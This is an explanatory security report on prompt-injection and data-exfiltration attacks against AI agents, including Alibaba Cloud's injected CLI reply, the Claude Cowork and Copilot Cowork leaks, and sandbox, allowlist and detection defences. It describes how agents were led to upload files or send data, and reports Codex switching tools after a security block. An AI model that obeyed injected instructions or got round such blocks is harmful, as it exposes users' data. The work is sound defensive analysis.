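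The details included the user's login name, the email address attached to their code, and the computer's public IP address. If the computer was a cloud machine, the agent was also to identify the machine, its provider and its region. The remaining details were the address of the project's code repository, the agent's name and model, its task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it could use. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, notes that the task, the rules and the list of tools together practically amount to the system prompt.

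The developer noted that his queries needed none of these details. Alibaba Cloud would normally see a customer's IP address anyway, but it could get most of the others only if the agent read local settings or described its own context.

The reply also presented following its instructions as the way to get the queries working again. This matters because a useful agent has to act on error messages. If a command fails because a region is missing, the user wants the agent to add the region and try again. Alibaba Cloud promotes the tool as suitable for agents, which can generate its commands and read the results directly. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode*, a documentation page for newer versions of the tool, describes a setting in which each error gives the cause of the failure and the next step. The reply appeared with version 3.3.4 and the setting needs version 3.5.0, so the setting probably played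 no part here. But it shows why developers can't simply train agents to ignore every instruction in an error.

### The developer's checks

Someone could have tampered with the developer's copy of the tool or intercepted his connection. He tested for interception by repeating the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, the digital document that ties a server to a domain name. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and his Mac had no extra certificate that would have let an interceptor pose as the company.

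Cornelißen also got the reply from a client other than the official tool, so a tampered copy is an unlikely cause. The request had to include the tool's exact identifying string, a short text containing its name and version. When he changed the string slightly, he got ordinary errors. He adds that the reply appeared even without an access key in the request.

All of these results came from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce them. That is only weak evidence against the developer's report, because a service can send different replies to different clients. The company's statement, published on 2 December, removed most of the doubt about where the text came from.

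### What the company's account leaves open

Alibaba Cloud made the statement through a customer service account on Weibo, a Chinese social network. It said a user's very frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered a policy that blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment the task was running in. The company said the purpose was to tell suspicious automation from ordinary use, and that it would use the data only for security. It said that in future it would act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and that "countermeasure information will no longer ..."

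This does not explain why a single request produced the reply. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left a trace tied to the developer's set-up. Since he got the reply without using an access key, the trace would have to be tied to something else, perhaps his IP address. A policy that combined a flagged address with the tool's exact string would fit everything the developer saw and the other user's failure to reproduce it. But Alibaba Cloud has not described its policy, and an exact match on that string would mostly have selected people using the official tool as intended.

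Some of the requested details are also hard to reconcile with the stated purpose. An agent's name might help a provider classify traffic, but it is much less clear why the provider would need the agent's full instructions or the address of a customer's code.

The developer may not have been the only recipient. According to Cornelißen, James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger published the same text about 40 minutes before the developer's queries failed. Kettle had been using an AI tool to test a target in a private bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws, when the target returned the text. Nobody has confirmed a connection between the two cases. If there is one, Alibaba Cloud had the text ready before the developer's heavy use began, and his case was part of a wider practice.

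Alibaba Cloud has not disclosed whether it received data from any agent. On 7 December Cornelißen found neither a security notice nor confirmation that the promised change was in place. He advises anyone who uses coding agents with cloud tools to search agent transcripts, command histories and proxy logs from late November onwards for the reply's characteristic terms. If any appear, the next step is to check whether the agent read local settings and sent anything. The transcript is likely to be the most useful, because a proxy that can't decrypt traffic would record only another connection to Alibaba Cloud.

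### What a valid certificate proves

A certificate lets a client confirm that it is talking to a server that controls a particular domain, and the encrypted connection stops anyone from altering the reply on the way. Both protections worked here, but they have no bearing on whether an agent should follow the instructions in the reply.

A genuine service may return text written by someone else. Error records often quote the input that caused the error, so a stranger who can make a program fail may be able to put text into its log. An agent that later reads the log through the cloud provider receives the stranger's text over a connection with a valid certificate.

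An allowlist of domains would not have helped either, because the return address was on the provider's own domain, which the customer had to permit for the agent to do its job. Sending the data there would still have been unauthorised, since the customer had approved the domain only for cloud queries.

Cornelißen wants the software around the model to enforce that limit by letting an agent read data or open a connection only when the user's task calls for it, never because a tool's reply contains an instruction to do so. AttriGuard, which repeats a step with the commands in outside text weakened, attempts this. If the reply were rewritten as a plain error, the agent would have little reason to look up the user's email address. Labels like those in FIDES could also block the transfer, as long as the policy did not list Alibaba Cloud among the permitted readers of local settings. Nobody has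 published a test of either system on this case.

Marking the reply as untrusted is a weaker measure. Cornelißen cites ARTEX, a security-testing framework that marked tool output as untrusted, but its model still carried out an injected command. The small model in the eBay experiment similarly ignored its delimiters.

### When a provider steers the recommendation

A provider can also profit from an injection without receiving any data. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines personal agents that recommend products and services. In the attack it describes, a provider controls only the text about its own offer. The provider knows nothing about the user, and the agent gains no new permissions. But the agent can read the user's notes and preferences, so a general instruction in the provider's text can get it to work out a sales argument tailored to the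 user.

The researchers tested 24 kinds of task, each with two invented users and three levels of difficulty, for 144 cases in total. In every case the agent could recommend one of three options, and the provider's option met the user's core requirements. The provider's option was better than its rivals at the easiest level and worse on quality and cost at the hardest. GPT-5 acted as the agent in three existing test environments, and six models simulated the user in turn. The table gives the average share of cases in which the simulated user chose the provider's option.

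| Environment | Neutral provider text | Injected provider text |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

The share rose in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. To find out why, Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the injection separately. With GPT-5 as both agent and user in PARE, an instruction to keep the provider's option in focus raised the share from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding an instruction to connect the option to the user's own circumstances raised it to 79.9%. The first instruction combined only with offers of future help gave a share of 34.0%, and all three parts together gave 88.2%.

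In a further test, they replayed 43 of the agent's proposals to the simulated user. Making the proposals more than twice as long increased acceptance only slightly, from 55.8% to 60.5%. The simulated user accepted 90.7% of proposals that correctly matched the option to its needs, although these were shorter than the originals.

These gains probably overstate how far the injection led users away from better choices. With neutral text in PARE, the agent almost never connected the provider's option to the user's notes, so the injection also made the agent more thorough. The gain was smallest in ProPerSim, which supplies relevant memories automatically and where the agent already made that connection whenever it recommended the option. A fairer control would be to ask the agent to personalise its advice for whichever option suited the user best. But better service can't be the whole explanation,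 because in the PARE test with GPT-5 as the user, the share who chose one of the two rival options fell from 24.3% to 1.4%.

Wang and colleagues also ran 25 longer conversations in which the provider wanted something else, such as attendance at an event or unpaid work. The agent supported the provider's goal in 23 of them, compared with 8 when the text was clean. The simulated user gave full final approval in 6, compared with 2, but this difference could be due to chance.

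All the users were models, so the rates don't predict how people would respond. The study measured choices, and no private data left the agent's environment. Such a recommendation is hard for a defender to detect because the network telemetry contains no unfamiliar host, and if the user accepts it, any connection that follows has the user's approval.

### Injected text on the live web

Other people are planting instructions for plainly criminal ends. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Such a page is evidence of an attempt, but money is lost only if an agent able to make payments visits the page, obeys the text and gets past any request for approval.

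Counts of pages that contain injected text are therefore a poor measure of harm. A scanner that searches for known wording could count Kettle's article, which reproduces an injection to warn people about it. The scanner could also miss the Alibaba Cloud reply, because the service sent that text only to requests with a particular identifying string. Pranks and attempts to influence search results need separate counts, since the people behind them may not be trying to steal data.

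In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes a public challenge to make an assistant called Fiu reveal a file of secrets by emailing it. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, but the secrets never leaked. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist injections, and had a short set of rules against following instructions in emails. Irarrázaval suspects that a smaller model would have done worse.

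The six thousand failed attempts are less reassuring than they sound because they were not independent. Fiu at first read emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks. Irarrázaval then gave each email a fresh context. After about 500 emails, Fiu had also noted in its memory that the messages looked like a coordinated security exercise. Fiu was told not to reply, so most senders probably got no feedback for improving their attacks, unlike the adaptive attackers in *BrowseSafe++*. The challenge still caused some harm, as processing the emails cost more than $500 and Google suspended Fiu's email account for three days.

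Criminals have also targeted coding agents directly. The anoni.net community's *AI 程式開發工具的擴充套件後門與惡意指引檔* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of security reports, describes a case that the company Forever Security published on 22 October. A file of about 13 kilobytes, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines, appeared in a customer's downloads folder under the name of a standard instruction file that coding agents read automatically. It contained instructions for Codex to change its machine-wide settings, register an MCP server chosen by the attacker and install a malicious package. Forever Security's product blocked the installation, and npm has since removed the package.

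The researchers did not know how the file got into the folder, but noted that a website can place a download there without the user clicking anything. Codex follows such files only in folders it trusts, and it trusts any folder the user has already worked in. The check therefore showed where the file was but not who wrote it, which is close to the mistake of trusting an instruction because it came from the right domain.

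The same digest describes an attack a week later that did get data out, without injected instructions. On 29 October someone placed tampered versions of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where they stayed for about 11 hours. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It sent the attacker the computer's and user's names, the public IP address, the email address attached to the user's code, and the names of environment variables, which are settings that programs read from the system. Alibaba Cloud's reply had contained a request for several of the same details, which an agent could have refused.

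## Claude Cowork and Copilot Cowork: what a list of approved hosts leaves open

The return address in Alibaba Cloud's reply was on a domain that customers had to allowlist. In 2026 PromptArmor found related gaps in two office assistants, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Claude Cowork runs on the user's computer and works on files in a folder the user chooses. Copilot Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud, mostly on Claude models, and works on the user's mail, chats and documents. In PromptArmor's attacks, Claude Cowork uploaded a file to a stranger's account on a permitted host, and Copilot Cowork sent its user a message that contacted an outside server when the user opened it.

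### How an allowlist works

The allowlist in the eBay experiment checked only the host name in the model's tool call, which is enough for an agent whose only tool fetches pages. It is not enough for an agent that can run commands, because a command can start other programs that open their own connections. For example, installing a software package may run scripts that contact hosts not named in the tool call.

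The check therefore has to run outside the programs it limits, and those programs must have no other way to reach the network. Anthropic's documentation describes such a design for Claude Code. When the sandbox is on, the operating system stops each shell command, and every process it starts, from connecting to anything except a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on their behalf. The proxy checks the requested host name against the list and opens or refuses the connection. A program that ignores the proxy can't connect at all, even to a permitted host. This breaks most database clients, but it would be worse if a program could bypass the check unnoticed.

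The sandbox, like the one in Codex, covers only shell commands. Claude Code's web-fetching tool and any MCP servers on the user's machine run outside it, so the list doesn't limit them. The user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine with its own network limits to put them behind the same boundary. Even that would not cover tools that run on a supplier's servers. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that Claude Cowork's web search and web fetch bypass its network controls, and calls this "documented but easy to miss".

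A helper program outside the sandbox can also let code get around the network block. Copilot Cowork runs code in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network access, but a service outside the sandbox copied files in and out and accepted web addresses from the sandboxed code. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports that a malicious script could use this service to exchange data with an outside server, even after the user pressed stop. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Microsoft on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it. Copilot's code sandbox also failed in ReLeak.

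### Why name lookups need a rule of their own

To connect to a host by name, a program needs the host's numeric address, which has to be looked up. The lookup is an outbound message that can reach a server run by the domain's owner, who then sees the name, and the name can contain private data. A sandbox that checks connections but allows any lookup can therefore still leak data. In Claude Code's sandbox, the proxy does the lookup, and only after checking that the name matches the list of approved hosts.

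The IP address that a lookup returns needs checking as well. The list approves a name, but the domain's owner chooses the address it leads to. An approved name could therefore lead back to the user's own machine, or to the internal service that gives programs on a cloud machine their credentials. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that lead only to such local addresses, although earlier versions connected to whatever address came back. The proxy still permits addresses on a private company network, since companies have internal sites there. It skips the check when a corporate proxy makes the lookup, so the corporate proxy needs a similar rule.

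### Claude Cowork: the right host and the wrong account

Claude Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and allowed traffic only to listed hosts. The list included Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, because Cowork needs it to function. But the API also accepts file uploads from anyone with an account, and the key sent with a request determines which account receives the file.

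Rehberger had already found this weakness in the code tool of Claude's chat product. In *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he explains that the tool's default network setting was called "Package managers only", but its list of approved hosts also included Anthropic's API. He reported the problem on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope. Five days later, Anthropic said that closing it had been a mistake and that such flaws were in scope.

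The weakness was still there when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack. A user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files and uploaded a document containing hidden instructions and the key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload a loan estimate to that account, where the attacker could open it. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything. The demonstration used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a similar attack worked on the more resistant Opus 4.5.

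Anthropic acknowledged the risk and promised an update to the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which Willison (2026) discussed on 30 May, describes the fix. A proxy in the virtual machine now intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Rehberger had proposed the same principle in October, saying that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

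The new proxy runs on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. Anthropic notes that if the agent gained full control inside the virtual machine, only the limits Anthropic enforces from outside it would still work. The account check runs inside, so it should stop an agent that follows injected instructions but may not stop a program that takes over the whole virtual machine.

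Anthropic concluded, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." It now treats each entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function at that host. A host name identifies a service, and thousands of strangers may have accounts with that service.

Willison has collected similar cases from other companies. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so an attacker's form could collect the contents of a user's mail. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service for recording web requests, where anyone could set up a page and read what arrived. Salesforce's list contained a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers registered it. The Salesforce case is a reason to review old entries as well as new ones.

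### Copilot Cowork: an internal message and an external request

Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork calls the approval system the product's "primary safety mechanism" and lists sending email and posting messages among the actions that need consent. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, found that Cowork sent emails and Teams messages without asking for approval if the recipient was the user, and that the user had no setting to change this.

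Even a message to oneself can leak data. Opening an email or Teams message can load an image from an outside server, and the image's address can carry data to that server, as in EchoLeak. The exception looks reasonable because a message to oneself doesn't seem to disclose anything, and Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* describes the relevant group of actions as those "involving other people".

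In PromptArmor's test, the user had uploaded a skill (a file of instructions for a type of task) that contained an injection. When the user asked for a summary of the week's work, Cowork obtained download links for recent files and put them in the addresses of images in a Teams message. The user only had to open the message for the links to be sent out. The links needed no login, so anyone who received one could download the file. Cowork's record of its actions did not show the message's harmful content, even when expanded.

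The attack worked in all five trials, with an injection that took up 5 of the skill's 81 lines. Five trials with one injection are little evidence of how often other injections would succeed. Choosing a stronger model did not help, because Opus 4.7 searched for recent documents more thoroughly than the model Cowork chose automatically, and so leaked more.

An allowlist on Cowork's sandbox would not have stopped this attack, because the sandbox never contacted the attacker. PromptArmor considers the problem a design risk rather than a specific bug, and reported no fix from Microsoft for this route. The August fix closed the separate hole in the sandbox. The June version of Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* still described approval for email and Teams posts without mentioning the exception.

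PromptArmor advises administrators to block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops Cowork from obtaining the links. But this severely restricts users, who can then view those files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel. Cowork can also still read the files, so injected instructions could have it put passages of text into an image's address. Removing outside images from messages that an agent writes would deal with the leak more directly, without affecting people's ordinary mail.

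### What each remedy protects and costs

| Remedy | What it protects | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network by default | Data that sandboxed code can read | Tools and helper services outside the sandbox | Installing software and using online services fail until someone adds hosts |
| A list for each task | Other tasks, which can't use the hosts | Misuse of a listed host during the task | Someone must judge every list |
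| Account binding | Data that would go to a stranger's account on a permitted host | Public posts from the organisation's own account | Decrypting traffic and writing a rule for each service |
| Blocking remote images | Data in image addresses | Links and link previews | Missing pictures in legitimate messages |
| Human approval of new hosts | Data bound for a host that the user recognises as wrong | Hosts already on the list, and anything approved without thought | Interruptions |

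Cutting off an agent's network access protects against data leaks from the widest range of causes. In February 2026, as a test, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine set-up work. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server 24 times. The request came from the user, so there was no injected text for a filter to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and on which files Claude could read would have stopped the attack.

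Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Security software on the user's computer can't see inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, and companies that rely on such software complained. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

Account binding is the most precise defence against the Claude Cowork attack, and Anthropic was well placed to build it because it runs both the agent and the API. A company that wants the same protection for a code-hosting site or a file-sharing service needs a proxy that can decrypt the traffic and recognise the company's own account. Even with such a proxy, binding would not have prevented the leak through GitHub's MCP server, because the agent published private code from the user's own account.

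Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real password or key, and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to chosen hosts. This keeps an attacker from stealing the key, but it doesn't stop an agent from uploading files with a key that the attacker supplies, as in the Cowork attack.

A rule about exact addresses is stricter than a list of approved hosts. Willison reports that Claude's web-fetching tool could fetch only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that the exception for links leaked data, because the agent's choice among a hostile site's links could convey information. Anthropic removed the exception, so the tool can no longer follow a link unless the address also comes from the user or a search, which makes it worse at research.

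For an agent that works on confidential files, the sensible default is to block all network access except to a short list of hosts for each kind of task, with account binding for any listed host that accepts uploads. This takes continuing work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own configuration.

### How well people judge approval prompts

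People are poor at judging permission requests, so asking a person about each new host is not a reliable way to avoid that work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

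Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 commands that auto mode had allowed.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because their own projects were not at risk. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing prompts with auto mode. But the decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since it compares testers in the same artificial setting. The experiment tested dangerous commands in general, not how well people judge unfamiliar hosts. Host names could be even harder to judge, since a prompt in the Claude Cowork attack would have named Anthropic's own domain, which most users would have had no reason to refuse.

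In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object to larger proposals, though perhaps often for reasons unrelated to security. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off altogether.

A good sandbox can make permission prompts less frequent. When Anthropic introduced one that let commands run freely inside fixed limits, with the network off by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. Users may then give the remaining prompts more attention, although Anthropic has not published a test of this.

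PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) recommends forbidding employees to choose "Don't ask again" when Cowork requests approval to send or change something. That choice skips similar prompts for the rest of the conversation, so forbidding it closes a gap. But it also produces more prompts, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people would read each one less carefully. The rule would not have stopped the message-to-self attack, which produced no prompt.

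Automatic review has limits too. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The safety research company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, and after Anthropic made improvements it still missed 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. Auto mode explains little of that result, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without such protection.

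### Network defaults in late 2026

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's October documentation. With it off, no allowlist limits the shell commands Claude runs. Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise, so a model, rather than a person, usually reviews those commands. In late October Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

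When a user turns the sandbox on, the list of permitted hosts starts empty. In auto mode, Claude names the hosts each command needs, the reviewing model checks them together with the command, and the permission ends when the command does. This is the narrowest form of a per-task list. However, an attacker who influences the agent could get it to propose the attacker's host, and the reviewing model would have to catch this. Organisations can avoid this risk by fixing the list centrally, so that Claude Code refuses any additions.

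By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing or the computer runs Windows without a Linux layer, unless a setting makes it quit instead. Also by default, if the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may try it again outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the user or the reviewing model must approve the retry, but it goes ahead automatically if a broad rule already permits the command. Administrators can switch off these retries.

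The proxy also doesn't decrypt traffic by default. It relies on the host name that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that a program may be able to exploit this to reach hosts not on the list. Anthropic gives a similar warning about allowing broad domains such as GitHub's. Companies that need a stronger guarantee can use their own proxy to inspect the traffic, but Claude Code's list then no longer applies to that traffic, so their proxy has to do all the filtering.

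Copilot Cowork's sandbox is meant to block network access, and the product asks for approval before most sensitive actions. For scheduled tasks, it may ask for these approvals during set-up so that the task can run unattended. An injection in a file that the task reads every week could then take effect with nobody watching. Copilot Cowork can also use the Edge browser on the user's computer, with access to sites where the user is already signed in. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot Cowork puts browser actions under existing tenant controls* (2026) reports that these browser tasks follow the organisation's existing rules for Edge and for data loss prevention. They also connect from the user's machine, so the organisation's proxy can log and block their connections.

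## Elastic's rules and Sophos's data: signs a defender can look for

A proxy or an endpoint monitor can log every connection an agent makes, but a security team still has to decide which ones to investigate. Elastic, which sells search and security software, publishes the detection rules it supplies to customers. Several of these rules concern AI agents and are a good guide to the signs a team could look for. However, in data from Sophos, a British security company, ordinary coding agents produce many of the same signs when nobody is attacking, so relying on them is risky.

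### A connection to a new domain

Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) is the rule that deals most directly with unapproved hosts. It applies only to Macs and searches network telemetry for connection attempts by listed AI tools, such as Claude, Cursor, Codex and Ollama, and by a few package runners that developers use to start MCP servers. It ignores many expected destinations, including AI vendors, package registries and large cloud services, and triggers an alert for any other domain that is new.

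A domain is "new" if it has not appeared in the previous seven days. Elastic's *New terms rules*, a guide to this type of rule, warns that a window of one to seven days may cause more false alarms, because things that happen rarely but regularly keep looking new. An agent that checks a supplier's website every second Monday would trigger the rule each time. The rule also checks only the domain, not which computer contacted it. If a company pools its logs and one agent contacts an attacker's domain on Monday, the rule will not raise an alert when five other agents contact it on Tuesday. An analyst should therefore search early for other machines that have contacted the domain, which is one of the checks Elastic recommends.

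Elastic gives the rule medium severity, with a risk score of 47. This seems right given the false alarms Elastic expects. Vendors move their services to new domains, package managers download components, and MCP servers contact the services they were built for. A developer who tries a new integration will almost always contact a new domain.

The recommended checks begin with what the domain is, when it was registered and what reputation it has. The analyst then examines the AI tool's command line and settings to find out whether a plugin, an MCP server or the user's prompt caused the connection. Other useful checks are whether the user was active at the time, whether the tool created or downloaded files around then, and whether anyone had recently added an MCP server.

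The rule matches the name of the program that opens the connection. When an agent runs a shell command, the connection often comes from a separate program that is not on the rule's list. Many MCP servers run under a general-purpose Node or Python process, which is not on the list either. A defender therefore also needs rules that follow an agent's child processes. The rule's expected destinations include Anthropic's domain, so it would not have flagged the file upload in the Claude Cowork attack.

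### Encoded data and missing permission checks

People who steal data often compress or encode it first. Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* triggers when an AI tool starts a process that encodes, compresses or splits data and then tries to connect to a public address within 30 seconds. Elastic calls this sequence "highly suspicious" and says legitimate AI workflows rarely encode data before sending it, but it publishes no figures to support this. It rates this rule medium too, and lists ordinary data processing and uploads of training data among the possible false alarms. One process has to do both steps, so the rule is best suited to scripts that pack data and send it themselves. If separate programs did each step, a defender would need a rule that links them through the agent that started both.

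Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass*, also rated medium, detects coding agents started with permission prompts turned off or with every action approved in advance. Working this way is risky but is not a sign of an attack. By Anthropic's figures, it is common enough that some companies could get an alert for one session in four. Elastic suggests exceptions for approved test machines with no outbound network access. The alert is probably most useful as background to another one, because the analyst then knows that the agent ran the commands that followed without asking for approval.

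In February 2026 Elastic (2026) added a rule that triggers when Elastic's endpoint software raises an alert about a process and either that process or its direct parent is an AI tool. The rule has a risk score of 99 and critical severity, the highest level. Sophos's data suggests that this rating is too high for a company whose developers use coding agents every day.

### Ordinary agents that look like intruders

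Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* (July 2026) examined a week of June telemetry from customers' Windows computers. Sophos selected cases where activity started by an AI coding agent had triggered rules written to catch human intruders. Some of those rules block the activity and others only record it. The percentages below are shares of computers, not of events, so one busy agent could not dominate them.

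| Behaviour | Share of blocking alerts | Share of silent alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | 10% or less |
| Execution of suspicious commands | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Running programs with a low reputation | 4.1% | 10% or less |
| Evasion of defences | 4.1% or less | 38.5% |
| Command and control | 4.1% or less | 34.0% |

Command and control is the traffic an intruder uses to direct a compromised machine. Agents' network calls can look like this traffic, and Sophos's engine mostly recorded these cases without blocking them. A security team that reviews only blocked activity would therefore miss most of the evidence about outbound connections.

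Sophos published no machine counts. The smallest total that fits its three stated shares of blocking alerts is 73, with 41 for credential access, 21 for execution, 3 for low-reputation programs and 8 for everything else. Larger totals would also fit, but the blocking data may come from only a few dozen machines. Sophos also doesn't report how many machines ran agents without triggering anything, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from its data. It calls the analysis a first pass and says the shift in what looks normal "is not large yet".

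The individual cases are more informative than the percentages. A popular add-on for coding agents decrypted saved browser data so that Claude Code could automate a browser. Codex tried to download a Python installer from the genuine Python website with a Windows utility that intruders often misuse. Sophos's software blocked this several times, and about ten minutes later Codex switched to another such utility. Trying a different method after a block used to be good evidence of a human intruder, but agents now do it routinely. Sophos's software also blocked Cursor from writing a script to the Windows startup folder, though Sophos could not confirm what the script was for.

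The Hacker News (2026) recommends adjusting execution rules so that a known agent working in its own project folder doesn't trigger them, but leaving rules about stored credentials unchanged. This is sensible because an agent that reads saved passwords, even for an innocent reason, exposes them to any injected instruction.

Sophos's *Fake AI, real malware* covers 86 customer cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that analysts had tagged as involving AI. Of these, 34 were real attacks, 25 were harmless developer tools that had triggered detections, and 27 only mentioned AI incidentally. Nearly all the real attacks used fake AI software to infect people's devices, and Sophos didn't confirm any case of a prompt injection taking over a genuine agent. In two cases a malicious package ran, but the investigators couldn't tell whether a person or an agent had installed it. Alerts from genuine coding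 agents in this set therefore usually had a harmless explanation. The cases don't show how many hijacked agents triggered no alert.

### A tunnel with two explanations

In August 2026 Elastic published an investigation of a developer's Mac. Analysts fully reconstructed the events but still could not tell whether there had been an attack. Two searches had led them to the machine, one starting from a domain with a poor reputation and the other from several alerts that had occurred close together. The first signs appeared on 20 July, when Elastic's software flagged tunnel and VPN programs as malicious files. On 22 July the number of child processes started by AI tools rose sharply.

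On 23 July, Claude Code was running with its permission prompts bypassed. It ran shell commands that logged in to a web address belonging to a free tunnel service, with the password visible in the command, and downloaded spending figures. The session also opened its own tunnel and installed startup items to keep it running after a restart. A tunnel program connects out to a provider, which creates a public web address and passes visitors back through that connection. People on the internet can then reach a service on the laptop, even though its firewall accepts no incoming connections.

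Several of Elastic's rules triggered, but none covered the whole sequence. Elastic judged that such activity deserved a high severity rating but was "not confirmed malware". The telemetry could have come from a developer asking Claude to publish a private dashboard and check that it worked from outside, but an intruder setting up lasting access would have left much the same traces. The tunnel provider's poor reputation couldn't show which explanation was right, because honest developers and criminals use the same free services. Elastic advises analysts to keep such alerts open, reconstruct the whole session and write down both explanations.

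The verdict is fair on that evidence, but the evidence didn't include what the developer had asked the agent to do. Endpoint telemetry doesn't record this, and Elastic's account doesn't mention anyone asking the developer, whose answer might have settled the case quickly. The tunnel needed attention even if the developer had requested it, because it exposed a service on a work laptop to the internet.

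### What agent hooks record

Endpoint software may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent chose a command, because both act under the same user account. Agent hooks can supply that information. A hook is a point in the agent's loop where the agent's software runs a program the operator has chosen, for example when a session begins, before a shell command or after a file edit. The software passes this program a structured description of the event. At some hooks it also waits for a reply, which can allow the action, refuse it or make the agent ask the user.

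Elastic's *13 million tool calls* explains how the company's security team used hooks in Cursor to build a tool log. A short script allows every action immediately, then records the time, user, computer, session and tool, and any command, file path or MCP server involved. In the two months after the rollout in May 2026, it logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. Such a log lets a team learn what is normal. In Elastic's example, agents on one machine usually read credential files about four times a day, so twenty reads in an hour, outside the project folder, would be worth investigating.

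To protect employees' privacy, the script does not record prompts, file contents or the model's replies. An analyst can therefore see that an agent contacted an unfamiliar address, but not whether the user asked for it. To compare a tool's arguments with the user's request, a company would also need to record the request, which it could keep under stricter access rules. Hooks can also fail. Cursor loads them only when it starts, so at first Elastic's deployment system reported success while no data arrived. A user with administrator rights can also remove them, and Elastic suggests looking for machines that stay active but stop sending events.

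Operators can also use hooks to block actions. In May 2026 the team behind Falco, an open-source security monitor, released an experimental program called Prempti that checks each tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, points out that Prempti checks only the call the agent declares. If the agent starts a program, Prempti has the command but no record of what the program then does. The same limit applies to any tool log. In the postmark-mcp case the tool call was correct, and the extra recipient would have appeared only in the mail log.

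### Five sources of evidence

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that security teams use to label alerts consistently. *ATLAS* (2020) added technique AML.T0086, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", in September 2025. The technique covers attacks in which a seemingly legitimate tool call sends sensitive data, in its input parameters, to an inbox, document or server that the attacker controls. The attacker may misuse a legitimate tool through prompt injection or use a malicious one. A poisoned tool can also change the inputs or destination of a legitimate one. MITRE gives the technique its highest maturity level, "Realized", which means it has been used in real attacks.

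D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, also has an entry for the technique, but MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* lists no digital artefacts for it yet. Defenders must therefore decide for themselves which records are relevant. The table shows one way to choose them.

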